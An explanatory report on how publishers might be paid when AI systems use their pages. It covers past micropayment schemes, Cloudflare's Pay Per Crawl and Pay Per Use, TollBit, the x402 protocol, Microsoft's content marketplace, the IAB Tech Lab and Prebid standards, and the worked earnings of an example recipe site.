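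Coil (2023) announced in February 2023 that it would shut down in March. In its farewell letter, it called its memberships a "stepping stone" toward an open standard and gave no other reason. A user commenting on Lawrence's (2023) *Changes to the Web Monetization ecosystem discussion post* asked whether the trouble had been the technology or a lack of users. Lawrence's employer, the Interledger Foundation, took over the work, and the standard, Web Monetization, still exists. Its new publishers are mostly small social networks, along with magazines such as *Smashing Magazine*, according to notes from a session at the standards body W3C (2025). But readers still need a compatible wallet, and one of the few available, Chimoney, stopped processing payments in April 2026, the Interledger Foundation (2026) reported. The foundation's developers have been working toward 10,000 active users, according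 to its *Engineering Blog*. That target is an eighth of the number Ctrl blog thought one creator would need.

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how publishers register their sites with Brave, a web browser company, and receive a small amount of its cryptocurrency when a user visits. Users don't have to buy these tokens, because Brave also gives them to people who agree to see advertisements in the browser. In effect, advertisers pay and users pass some of the money on. The scheme therefore doesn't depend on readers spending their own money, so it can't show whether they would. Brave said in 2025 that it had more than 100 million monthly users, but this includes people who never use the tokens.

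Lack of technology is a fair explanation for the failure of some early systems, which were awkward to use and accepted by few sites. It may also partly explain Coil's failure, since no major browser had the payments built in. But Blendle worked well and had the leading newspapers on board, and it failed because too few readers wanted to buy single articles. Flattr's first version relied on a button that people forgot to click. The company fixed this by making payments automatic, but it still struggled to get people to put any money in and never became a real source of income for publishers.

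### What readers do pay for

Readers who pay mostly do so by the month or year. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2025, 18% of people across 20 richer countries had paid for online news in the previous year, a share that has hardly changed for some time. Much of that money goes to a few well-known titles. Between Blendle's launch and its end, *The New York Times* grew from about 760,000 digital subscribers to nearly 10 million.

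A creator working alone can sell subscriptions too. Substack, which hosts paid email newsletters and keeps 10% of what they earn, announced in March 2025 that it had passed five million paid subscriptions. On Patreon, fans support creators with monthly payments, often in return for extras, and the company takes 8 to 12%. Patreon reported more than 80 million users in April 2026, though many of them don't pay anyone.

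The card fee is much smaller relative to a monthly payment than to a 10-cent one. Suppose the recipe site offered a membership at $5 a month through a platform that keeps 10%. The platform would take 50 cents and the card processor about 45, leaving the site about $4.05. The site would need about 490 members to replace its $2,000 of advertising revenue, or roughly one for every 200 visits it gets in a month. It could also keep the advertising by leaving the recipes free and selling members something extra.

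For a writer with a loyal following, 490 members is a realistic goal, but most creators earn far less than the well-known ones. In 2023 more than 17,000 writers earned something on Substack, and the top ten together made over $25 million a year. The mathematics teacher's website has brought in an average of $62.28 a month since 2012, before running costs. One Mathematical Cat's *How much money does this website make?* lists her monthly income from advertisements, affiliate links, downloads, donations and her own books.

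Her readers probably value the lessons, but a student stuck on fractions wants one explanation tonight and may never need the site again, so a membership is worth little to him. A newsletter suits a writer whose readers want to hear from that person every week, and a site that answers single questions for strangers doesn't have that relationship with its readers.

### When software does the paying

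Some of the old objections to micropayments are weaker if a program spends the money. A user could give an AI assistant $5 a month and let it pay up to 10 cents for a page when it needs one. The limits would prevent a surprise bill, and she wouldn't have to think about each purchase. Systems such as the x402 protocol now let software pay for a page as it requests it. Downes.ca's *Fame vs Fortune* (2003) anticipated this in reply to Shirky, arguing that a successful payment system would automate the small decisions.

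Szabo had doubts about such "intelligent agents". Somebody else writes the program, so the user can't easily tell whether it spends her money in her interest or the seller's. She would also have to explain what she likes, and people often don't know until they see it. In a later post, Unenumerated (2006), he saw "vast potential" in tools that reduce the effort of buying, but still thought it hard to find out what people want. Current AI models make that easier, since a user can describe her wishes in ordinary language. They don't remove the worry about whose interests the program serves, particularly if the company running it would prefer to spend less.

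Flattr and Coil had already taken most payment decisions away from readers, and few people joined. An AI company can get around that problem by paying from its own income, so that one decision covers millions of readers who never have to pay a site themselves. But free alternatives still compete with paid pages. If four lentil soup recipes are free and a fifth costs 10 cents, a program can look through all five before a cook has opened one, without favouring any site. The company will pay for the fifth only if that page has something the other four lack.

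## How does charging AI crawlers for each page work?

The best-known scheme for payment per fetch is Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare launched as a private beta on 1 July 2025. Requests to a site that uses Cloudflare pass through Cloudflare's network first, so Cloudflare can block a crawler until its operator agrees to a price.

According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), many publishers thought they had to either let AI companies take everything for free or shut them out. To sell access, a publisher had to know the right person at an AI company and negotiate a one-off deal, which small publishers can't do. With Pay Per Crawl, the owner of the example recipe site could set each crawler to "allow", "charge" or "block" without speaking to anyone.

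### A crawler buys the soup page

A web server begins every reply with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded, and 404 means the server can't find the page. Code 402, "Payment Required", has existed since the 1990s, but the standard reserved it for future use and hardly anyone used it, according to VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026). Pay Per Crawl uses code 402 to quote a price to the crawler.

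Suppose a crawler wants the lentil soup page and the owner charges 1 cent per fetch. The crawler first has to prove which company runs it. Crawlers usually give a name with each request, but any program can give any name, so an impostor could run up another company's bill. Cloudflare therefore requires a digital signature, using a method called Web Bot Auth. The AI company creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address that it registers with Cloudflare. Its crawler signs every request with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the published key. In Cloudflare's example, the signature expires after an hour, which limits how long anyone could reuse an intercepted request.

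If the signed request doesn't offer payment, Cloudflare replies with code 402 and a line giving the price. *Crawl pages*, part of Cloudflare's technical documentation, shows this line as `crawler-price: USD 0.01`, which is also the price in the example. The crawler doesn't get any of the recipe yet. To accept the price, it repeats the request and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`. If the two amounts differ, it gets another 402.

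A crawler can avoid a second request by stating the most it will pay in its first, which saves both sides some work over millions of pages. If its limit is 5 cents, it gets the soup page straight away and pays the owner's price of 1 cent. If the owner charges 6 cents, the crawler gets a 402 with that price and can decide whether to try again.

Once the price is agreed, Cloudflare delivers the page with code 200 and a line confirming the charge, `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`. Failed deliveries are free, according to Cloudflare's *FAQs*, but the AI company pays for every successful one, even if its crawler fetches the same page twice. The company has to set its own spending limit.

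Cloudflare then adds up the charges, bills the AI company and passes the earnings on to the publisher. It acts as "merchant of record", meaning the seller on the AI company's bill, so the food blogger doesn't have to send invoices. Publishers manage their payments through the processor Stripe, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)*. The fixed 30-cent card fee makes it impossible to sell a single recipe for 10 cents, but it hardly matters here because one bill can cover many thousands of fetches.

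A publisher can also set "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account. That crawler can't pay, so the setting blocks it, but the reply includes a price in case the operator wants to pay later. A crawler set to "block" gets code 403 and no price, according to Cloudflare's *Error codes*.

In August 2025, Cloudflare began letting publishers write their own 402 messages, with prices and licensing instructions, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. In December, Cloudflare (2025) gave verified crawlers a way to look up which sites charge without sending trial requests. It also made crawlers include their price offer in the signature, which stops anyone altering the amount on the way. At first a publisher could set only one price for its whole site, but by November 2026 it could vary the price by content, as Rijo reports from the Prebid guide.

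### TollBit's separate site for machines

TollBit, which sells access to the pages of more than 6,000 publishers, has each publisher create a separate address, such as tollbit.example.com, where programs can fetch its pages. The publisher must also prove that it owns its main address and send TollBit its server logs, which automatically record every request. Pages at the separate address contain the text without the advertising and menus, so they are easier for AI companies to use. TollBit gives the example of a recipe, whose instructions are often hard to find among the videos and links to other pages.

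The AI company's crawler sends a signed token with its request. The token specifies the page, the licence and the highest price the company will pay. If the price has risen above that limit, the crawler receives a 402 ("Payment Required") response. The cheaper of the two standard licences allows the company to summarise the page in an answer, and the other allows it to show users the full text.

Publishers can set separate prices for single pages or whole sections of a site. They can also charge more for new articles, for example during the first 24 hours, and less afterwards. This suits newspapers better than recipe sites, because a recipe is worth about as much next year as it is today. TollBit pays publishers through Stripe in the first days of each month for the previous month.

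TollBit's system is close to payment per use. An AI company can crawl pages for free to build an index, and it pays when it takes the full text to use in an answer or to display. It can also store its own copies and report each use to TollBit, which works out the fee. If a reader clicks through from the answer to the publisher's site, TollBit can reduce or cancel the fee.

### Software that pays as it goes

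With Pay Per Crawl and TollBit, the AI company needs an account before it can buy anything. Setting one up is a small burden for a company that fetches millions of pages, but a large one for an AI agent that needs one page from a site it has never used. Agents often get stuck when they have to register and enter a card number, which a person can do.

The x402 protocol, created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is named after the 402 status code and removes the registration step. The agent requests the page and receives a 402 response with a price and payment instructions. It pays, then repeats the request with proof of payment. The payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments* explains that stablecoins go directly from buyer to seller with no card fee, which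 makes payments of less than a cent practical.

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, launched a standards group for the x402 payment protocol, according to The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Monetization Gateway for Stablecoin Payments via x402*. Later versions of x402 may also accept cards and bank accounts. Cloudflare has proposed a deferred payment option that would link x402 to Pay Per Crawl.

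Cloudflare's main product for x402 is the Monetization Gateway. Lohe (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, says that Cloudflare's customers will be able to charge for web pages, datasets and online tools, and that Cloudflare will check the payments. Lohe's example prices include a few cents for a web search and 99 cents for a customer-support problem that software has solved. A waiting list opened in July 2026, and a closed beta began on 30 September. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, reports that the beta is limited to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States and that agents pay in USDC, a token tied to the dollar.

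Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three early sellers: Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, the search company Ceramic.ai, and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge for AI models, data and tools that agents use, rather than for articles or recipes. An American food blogger could apply to join them, though a British one would have to wait. The American would earn tokens and then have to exchange them for dollars.

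Amazon has a similar product. The Sociable's *Cloudflare and AWS push for a new payment model* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, its cloud-computing arm, worked with Coinbase to add charges for AI traffic to its web firewall, which screens requests before they reach a site. The Prebid guide also lists a charge per request, paid in stablecoins, on CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering web pages.

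| System | What the buyer needs first | How the publisher gets its money | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | An account with Cloudflare | Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays out | Closed beta |
| TollBit | An account with TollBit | Monthly, through Stripe | Open to publishers that sign up |
| Monetization Gateway | A wallet with USDC | In USDC | Closed beta in the United States |
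| Amazon's charge for AI traffic | A wallet with stablecoins | In stablecoins | On offer to Amazon's customers |

### Prices and earnings

The lowest price a publisher can set in Pay Per Crawl is $0.001, a tenth of a cent. At that price, a million paid fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. Cloudflare hasn't published the size of that share or named the crawlers that pay. Its launch post gives no earnings, as you'd expect for a new product, but Conroy gives none a year later either. TollBit's guide to its platform includes a sample rate of $5 per thousand uses, or half a cent each, but not the total publishers have received. According to the guide, nobody yet knows the fair price for using a page in an answer.

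These prices are low compared with advertising. The example recipe site earns 2 cents from a human visit, so it would need 20 paid fetches at the minimum price, or four at TollBit's sample rate, to match that. To replace the full $2,000 it earns each month, it would need two million paid fetches at the minimum price, or about 17 for every human page view.

AI bots don't come anywhere near that often. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives TollBit's figures for the last quarter of 2025, when its publishers had one visit from an AI bot for every 31 from people. At that ratio the recipe site would get about 3,200 bot visits a month. If each one were a paid fetch, the site would earn:

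- $3.20 at Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001
- $16 at TollBit's sample rate
- $32 at 1 cent per fetch.

To reach $2,000, it would have to charge about 62 cents a page, and few AI companies would pay that for one soup recipe among many.

But bot traffic is growing quickly. At the start of 2025, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits, so the ratio rose more than sixfold within the year. If it rose that much again, the recipe site would get about 21,000 bot visits a month, worth $21 at the minimum price or $210 at 1 cent. Even if every bot paid, this would still be a small part of the site's old income.

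Sites that AI companies crawl much more heavily are the best case for higher earnings, but even they would earn little. Tsuchimoto (2026), in *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代*, gives Cloudflare's ratios of crawler visits to referrals as 1,100 to one for OpenAI and 42,000 to one for Anthropic. If OpenAI paid the minimum price for every fetch, a site would earn $1.10 for each visitor OpenAI sent, which is 55 times what the recipe site earns from a visitor. But AI companies send so few visitors that the total would be small. A site that got 100 visitors a month from OpenAI would earn $110 from its fetches.

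### One payment, thousands of answers

The number of times a crawler fetches a page is a poor measure of the page's value to an AI company. Conroy, whose employer invented Pay Per Crawl, calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because a crawler may fetch a page once for use in thousands of answers, or many times for use in none.

Suppose an AI company fetches the soup page once at the minimum price, a tenth of a cent, and uses the stored copy in 2,000 answers. If one in a hundred readers of those answers would otherwise have visited the site, it loses 20 visits, or 40 cents of advertising, which is 400 times what it was paid.

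How much a publisher earns therefore depends heavily on how long the company keeps its copy. If people asked ChatGPT about lentil soup all day and night, and it fetched the page again every half hour, as in TollBit's tests, it would fetch the page 48 times a day, or 1,440 times a month. At the minimum price, one such service would pay at most $1.44 a month for the page, however many answers it wrote from it. A service that kept its copies for a week would pay less than a cent a month.

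A publisher could raise its price to allow for the stored copies, but it doesn't know how many answers each copy will be used in. The right price for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be far too high for a start-up with a thousand. Pay Per Crawl's FAQs describe a single price for every crawler that the publisher charges, so both pay the same for a copy.

Training makes the mismatch larger, because the AI company needs the page only once to train a model that people may use for years. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. TollBit found the opposite trend in the second half of 2025, when training crawls fell by about 15% and fetches by retrieval bots rose by about 33%. The two companies serve different sites and their figures cover different months, so both may be right. Cloudflare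 attributes another 36% or more of crawler activity to crawlers that combine search, training and work for agents. When one of these crawlers fetches a page, a publisher that wants to charge more for training can't tell how the AI company will use it.

Payment per fetch works better for an agent that buys a page on behalf of one person. If a thousand cooks each send an agent to the same soup recipe, the site gets a thousand payments, much as it would once have had a thousand visits. This depends on the company that runs the agents not saving a copy and reusing it for other cooks.

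The scheme also charges AI companies for text they already have. By Conroy's figures on unchanged pages, such text would account for more than half of the fees if every well-behaved crawler paid. Paying for every fetch gives the companies a good reason to stop fetching unchanged pages, and if they did, publishers that relied on those fees would lose much of their fee income.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began a pilot with OpenAI that uses signals from its network to separate pages that have changed from those that haven't, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare gives OpenAI network signals*. In October, Cloudflare (2026) described the work as a way to help AI services keep up with changes and make fewer wasted requests. The next month, Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reported that OpenAI pays for these signals, according to Cloudflare's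 chief executive.

OpenAI is paying to know when a page has changed, which doesn't necessarily mean that it pays publishers for the page itself. The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* described the pilot as about discovery, not licensing. Site owners benefit because they serve fewer pointless requests, but a publisher that charges per fetch loses a sale each time a hint prevents a request. If hints stopped half of the paid fetches, the publisher would have to double its price to earn the same amount.

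Cloudflare is now changing Pay Per Crawl into a scheme called Pay Per Use, which pays when content appears in a result.

### Charges that a publisher can check

Payment per fetch has the advantage that publishers can check each charge against a request in their own logs. If the recipe site's logs show 3,200 successful fetches by paying crawlers at 1 cent each, the AI companies owe $32. The site's owner couldn't check how many times a chatbot had used her page, since that happens on the AI company's computers. Publishers also depend on AI companies' honesty when those companies report their use of stored copies to TollBit.

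Setup is also easy for a site that already uses Cloudflare. The Prebid guide calls Pay Per Crawl "a setting rather than an integration", meaning that the owner doesn't need a programmer. TollBit takes more work, but a publisher can set it up without negotiating with anyone, and its standard licences save a small site the cost of a lawyer. Simple setup matters because even an hour of work is hard to justify for a blogger who might earn $3 a month.

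All of this works only if a crawler can't get the page without paying. Koichiro Otobe, whom Tsuchimoto quotes on Cloudflare's plans, thinks sites must block unauthorized crawling before any payment scheme can work.

### Researchers, archives and the open web

Libraries and archives also use crawlers to save copies of web pages before they disappear, and researchers use them to study how language or prices change. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known free licences for creative work, warns in its brief *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) that "overbroad and indiscriminate" charging could shut out researchers, educators, nonprofits and cultural heritage institutions.

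Prices that are trivial for an AI company could be a serious expense for these groups. A researcher who needed a million pages would pay $1,000 at Cloudflare's minimum price and $10,000 at 1 cent per page. An archive that saved a billion pages would pay at least $1 million, and would pay again each time it returned to record changes. Charging could also obstruct uses that the law allows. Copyright law in some countries lets researchers analyse text without the owner's permission, but they can't do so if the network won't deliver the pages without payment.

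Creative Commons accepts that systems that charge crawlers may help websites pay for new work or deal with uses that replace their own pages. But it objects to charging everyone alike, so exemptions for public-interest users would address much of its concern. A publisher can already set an archive's crawler to "allow" and an AI company's to "charge", and some systems let sites limit how fast a crawler works instead of blocking it. A site can also ask for attribution instead of money.

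Exemptions are harder to arrange for people the publisher doesn't know. A large archive can register its crawler and sign its requests, but a student with a short program probably won't. The owner of a recipe site won't review applications from students, although she would lose almost nothing by exempting them. Whoever chooses the default settings will therefore decide most exemptions.

Cloudflare's role is part of what Creative Commons means when it warns of new "web gatekeepers". The company verifies the crawlers, collects the money and keeps an undisclosed share, and it is also helping OpenAI to crawl less. A publisher could avoid some of this dependence by running its own payment system with x402, an open protocol for which Cloudflare offers free software. The software can set different prices for different parts of a site and take payment in USDC, but installing it requires a programmer.

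## How does payment for each use or citation work?

Payment per use is meant to reward a publisher for every answer that draws on its page, even if the AI company fetched the page only once. The two sides then have to agree on what counts as a use.

### Five events that could trigger a payment

Suppose a cook asks a chatbot whether she can freeze lentil soup. The system runs three searches, on freezing soups, cooked lentils and thawing, and each returns ten results. Some pages appear in more than one search, so there are 24 different pages. The system gives the model the full text of eight. Four of the eight contribute something to the answer, such as the storage time or a warning that red lentils go mushy. The chatbot links to three pages, and one reader in a hundred clicks a link.

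These numbers are invented except the last, which is the click rate Pew found for links inside Google's summaries. Any of the five steps could trigger a payment. The table assumes that the AI company sets aside 1 cent per answer for its sources and divides it equally among the pages that qualify. The last column compares the result with the 2 cents that the example recipe site earns from a visit.

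| Trigger | Pages paid | Payment per page | Payments needed to earn 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page appears in the search results given to the model | 24 per answer | 0.04 cents | 48 |
| The model reads the page | 8 per answer | 0.125 cents | 16 |
| The page shapes the answer | 4 per answer | 0.25 cents | 8 |
| The answer cites the page | 3 per answer | 0.33 cents | 6 |
| The reader clicks the link | 1 per 100 answers | $1 | 1 |

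If the AI company instead paid a fixed price per event, its total bill would depend on which event triggered payment. At TollBit's sample rate of half a cent, this answer would cost 1.5 cents if the company paid per citation and 12 cents if it paid per search result. The gap could grow, because Conroy expects AI agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question. Buyers will therefore offer much less for an appearance in the search results than for a citation.

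Paying for pages that shape the answer comes closest to paying for value, but a page's influence is the hardest thing to measure. The search system can record which pages it returned and which ones it passed to the model, but not which page supplied the storage time, especially if three of them gave the same one. Citations are easy to see but can mislead, because the model may take the warning about red lentils from the example site and link only to a better-known site that says something similar.

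Payment per click is the easiest kind for a publisher to check, because the visits appear in its own logs. But it pays for readers who already bring in advertising money, and pays nothing for the far more numerous readers who get their answer from the AI and don't visit the site.

### Cloudflare's Pay Per Use

Cloudflare announced Pay Per Use in July 2026 and opened a beta on 30 September. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), the AI company reports when it uses a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing, payouts and reports to publishers. As with Pay Per Crawl, the owner of a small site doesn't have to send invoices or negotiate.

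However, Cloudflare has less information about each sale than it did under the old scheme. It can see every fetch, but it learns about answers only from the AI company's reports.

The publisher also has less control over the price than in Pay Per Crawl, where it could set its own. In Pay Per Use, AI companies bring their own payment models and Cloudflare offers these to the sites on its network. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare doesn't decide what a citation or a search result is worth either. The food blogger can accept or decline the buyer's terms, but losing one lentil soup recipe makes little difference to the buyer. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, describes the same weakness in the wider market for content used in answers.

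Conroy's July announcement named two partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic's "pay-per-query" scheme pays only publishers who have opted in, and only when their content appears in Ceramic's search results, the first trigger in the table. By that rule, a site would earn something even if the model never read its page.

Ceramic can count these appearances easily because it produces the results. It also has an obvious way to fund payments, since Cloudflare lists it among the first sellers to charge AI agents through the Monetization Gateway. When the scheme was announced, neither company had published how much publishers would receive. Suppose a search service charged agents 1 cent per search and split half of it equally among the ten sites in the results, so that each site got 0.05 cents. The example site would need 40 appearances to match one visit and four million a month to replace its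 $2,000. It would need more appearances if the price per search were lower.

Ceramic's publishers also get reports through Cloudflare that list the top queries that brought up their content, the page and passage that appeared, and its average position in the results. The food blogger might learn that many people ask about freezing lentil soup and write a page about it. For a small site, this information could be worth more than the early payments.

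In You.com's version, an agent pays for a specific piece of premium content when it needs it, and neither side has to commit to anything in advance. Each sale is a separate transaction, which leaves less room for disputes over counting. But Conroy doesn't say whether the agent's owner may keep the text and use it in later answers. The scheme seems better suited to a trade journal with a paid archive than to a recipe site whose rivals are free. PPC Land found no published prices for You.com in July either.

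Conroy calls the whole effort an experiment and admits that Cloudflare doesn't yet know how well it will work across the internet.

### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace gives publishers more say over the price, because they set the terms for their content and companies building AI products choose what to license. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* says these licences cover "specific grounding scenarios", which means retrieval and not training. Publishers keep ownership of their work and receive reports on how buyers used it.

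According to Technology Record's *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use*, publishers set their own prices. Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?* describes these more narrowly as minimum prices, which buyers can refuse to pay. Microsoft says publishers "will be paid on delivered value", a phrase that doesn't specify how that value is measured.

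Nikhil Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told Digiday that pricing was still "extremely complex". Pricing each piece of content and each use separately might be fairer to publishers, but an AI company that answers millions of questions couldn't predict its bill. Kolar wants simpler and more consistent pricing. Szabo made much the same argument about readers and micropayments.

Prices could vary with the content, its age and the question it helps answer. Digiday contrasts a long investigation with football scores, and quotes a publishing executive who expects a good price for a popular annual feature on its first day but probably not on its second. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an ad-management company, says an investment question is worth more to an AI company than one about the most popular Pokémon. A recipe site would probably do badly on this measure, since few companies can make much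 money from questions about recipes. A local newspaper might do better. TollBit's co-founder told Digiday that local news, academic papers and paywalled articles get higher prices on its platform because they are harder to replace.

Microsoft says the marketplace will support publishers of all sizes, including "specialized and independent voices". It also wants to spare publishers and AI companies from negotiating one-to-one deals. But the publishers that helped design it were large. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* names the Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People, USA Today and Vox Media.

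Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* reports that a small publisher can fill in a form to express interest in joining the marketplace, a project Microsoft describes as "early-stage". This doesn't guarantee a place or a sale. In June 2026, Brookings still described local newspapers, specialised outlets and individual creators as effectively absent from AI licensing.

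Microsoft runs this market and is also a buyer in it. It tested the system with Copilot, its own AI assistant, and then began to connect Yahoo. Brookings calls this a "double bind" for publishers because AI products take away their visits, and some of the companies behind those products control the market where publishers hope to recover the lost revenue. When Copilot uses an article, the publisher depends on Microsoft for both the payment and the report that justifies it.

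### The IAB Tech Lab's standard

A publisher that wants to sell through Cloudflare, TollBit and Microsoft has to deal with three systems. The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising standards body, is trying to write common rules. According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab launches content monetization protocols for AI working group*, the Lab released a first framework in June 2025 and estimated at the time that AI answers were costing publishers $2 billion a year in advertising revenue.

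The framework covers payment per crawl and payment per query, but the organisation's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, prefers the second. In *Media Briefing*, Davies quotes Katsur's hypothetical case of one crawl that feeds 10,000 queries. The publisher would get 1 cent in total at a rate of 1 cent per crawl, but a dollar at a hundredth of a cent per query. Katsur also wants publishers to be able to sort their content into tiers with different licences.

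The proposal is now called the Content Monetization Protocol, or CoMP. AdExchanger's *Will AI Companies Pay Publishers?* gives the example of an article about 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Its publisher would earn something every time the article informed an answer, and could block crawlers that didn't pay. CoMP is meant to use the third trigger in the table, where payment is due when a page shapes the answer. It therefore depends on attribution, as Bannister told Davies, because somebody has to work out which sources contributed.

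Progress has been too slow to meet the need. Katsur's organisation planned to release the first version in autumn 2025. That July, so many advertising-technology companies attended the working group's first meeting that some publishers became wary. One publishing executive told Digiday that publishers and AI companies should talk directly, without advertising vendors in the middle. Katsur agreed that the meeting had been lopsided and said the next one was better.

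The IAB Tech Lab previewed the protocol at an industry conference, but AdExchanger's account still describes what would happen if the organisation "gets its way". A standard can specify how an AI company should report a query and pay for it, but it can't force the company to do either.

In mid-2025, without waiting for a common standard, TollBit began letting publishers charge per query through Microsoft's NLWeb protocol, alongside its charges for access.

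### When the buyer does the counting

An AI company that pays per use saves money by reporting fewer uses. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes the scheme as paying for "the AI uses that buyers report". If a chatbot uses the soup page in 500 answers and the chatbot's owner reports 400, the food blogger loses a fifth of her fee and has no obvious way to find out. If Cloudflare's reports rest on the same count, she can't use them to check it.

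Even an honest company's figures can differ from what a publisher would expect. The company might count a conversation with five questions about one recipe as a single use, or store an answer, show it to a thousand people and report it once. A contract can specify how to count such uses, but a small publisher usually gets a standard contract that someone else wrote.

The blogger can roughly check the company's citation count against the site's logs. Every visit from a link in a chatbot's answer must have followed a citation, so the company can't plausibly report fewer citations than the site received visits. If it reports 500 citations and the logs show 40 visits, the click rate would be 8%, far above the 1% Pew found in Google's summaries. At 1%, those 40 visits would imply about 4,000 citations. The gap might justify asking the company about its count, but it wouldn't prove underreporting,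 since click rates differ between services and kinds of questions.

She could also ask the chatbot about lentil soup many times and count how often it cites her. A measurement company could do this for thousands of sites. It could learn whether a chatbot ever cites a page, but not how many times real users saw the citation, because outsiders don't know how often people ask each question.

A task force at Prebid, whose guide set out the four ways to pay, has a more thorough proposal called RAMP. *What this task force is trying to solve* describes it as an open protocol through which an AI product could find, buy and report on content from any participating publisher, with "cryptographic accountability at every hop". If each party digitally signs its part of a transaction, none of them can easily change the record later. AI companies would pay for every retrieval, which is easier to count reliably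 because it involves the publisher's system as well as the buyer's. But this is closer to paying for access than for use, because a signature on the retrieval can't show how many answers the AI company later wrote from the text.

Prebid looks to OpenAttribution, a separate non-profit, to measure that later stage. An independent organisation has no reason to report fewer uses, but it still needs data from inside the AI company. Two publishers were adopting RAMP, but no marketplace was. TollBit told the task force that it wouldn't adopt any standard until others had widely adopted it. The platforms that sell advertising space for publishers weren't interested either, partly because they had no relationships with AI companies.

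In Britain, Paul Hood, a former newspaper executive, set up a non-profit project called Digital Pathfinder to record the use of licensed content on a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter. Programs attached to the record could then pay royalties automatically. Davies describes this as an experiment. The record would protect a publisher against a company that changed its figures after reporting them, but it would not reveal that a company had left a fifth of its uses out of its original report.

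An outside auditor with access to the AI company's systems could catch such omissions. One blogger can't pay for an audit that might recover $3, but an organisation that represents thousands of publishers could. Cloudflare is big enough to demand an audit for them, but it may not want to press AI companies because it needs them to join its scheme. Conroy's announcement doesn't mention an outside audit. Brookings wants governments to require AI companies to disclose how they use publishers' work, which would also help publishers that have no intermediary.

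Payment schemes run by AI companies have the same problem. In *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, Rijo (2026) asks who can check the payouts in Google's pilot.

### Fewer links and more spam

Bannister predicted that charging per crawl would lead AI companies to crawl far less. A charge per citation could similarly lead them to include fewer links. If a company pays half a cent for each of three citations in an answer, removing one cuts the cost of that answer's sources by a third, which would save $5 million over a billion such answers. The company could also answer from the model's memory, without looking anything up, or use a free page that has the same information.

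With fewer links, the publisher would then lose some of the visits that AI answers still send, as well as the fee. Chatbot companies have some reason to keep their links, because users want to check important answers, but less reason to provide a third source for a minor question such as how long soup keeps in a freezer.

A fee for each page read avoids this problem, because the company has already paid by the time it decides whether to show a link. But the fee gives the company a reason to read fewer pages. If the company pays a fixed sum per answer, as in the table, an extra source costs it nothing, but the sites have to split that sum.

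Publishers would also respond to the fees. If each appearance in search results earned money, someone could use an AI model to write thousands of pages on freezing soup, each aimed at a slightly different question, or split one useful page into ten thin ones to collect ten payments. Ceramic's reports could help honest bloggers find out what readers want, but they would also give spammers the same list of questions.

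Companies already sell services for appearing in AI answers, even where a citation earns no fee. PPC Land reports that HubSpot, a marketing-software company, launched a $50-a-month product for this in April 2026. Direct payments would give more people a reason to buy such services or to manipulate the answers on their own.

A buyer could limit spam by paying each site only once per answer or by rejecting copied pages. It could also accept only publishers it has checked, which is simpler but would exclude many honest small sites. Payment per citation may favour large publishers even without such a rule. Digiday asks whether the money would go mostly to brands that AI systems already cite often. The food blogger could supply the warning about red lentils, but a national newspaper could receive the fee because its name is more familiar.

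### Which AI companies take part

The two buyers in Cloudflare's July announcement, Ceramic and You.com, have far fewer users than the largest chatbots and search engines. Microsoft, with Copilot, is the largest company with a named product in a marketplace of this kind. Yahoo, the other buyer named when that marketplace launched, has also taken a collective licence for content in AI search, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Most of Prebid's examples of AI products that might buy from marketplaces are little known, such as Particle and Brightwave.

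OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not among the buyers named in Cloudflare's July announcement or at the launch of Microsoft's marketplace. Southern reported that OpenAI pays Cloudflare for signals about changed pages, but these payments don't depend on whether ChatGPT uses those pages. Google has a separate pilot with its own rules. Southern (2026) compares the three companies' schemes in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* and finds that they differ in how they pay, how much control site owners have and what they report.

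No payout figures are public for Pay Per Use, Ceramic, You.com or Microsoft's marketplace. A food blogger who joined one of them today would have no published earnings from a similar site for estimating whether she would make $2 a month or $200.

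## What do AI companies pay when they share revenue or set the price themselves?

One programme with reported earnings for small sites is Google's AI contribution pilot. By September 2026, Google had been testing it for less than a year and was paying about 100 publishers whose pages helped to produce answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and its chatbot, Gemini. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported what some of them earned, citing people familiar with the payments.

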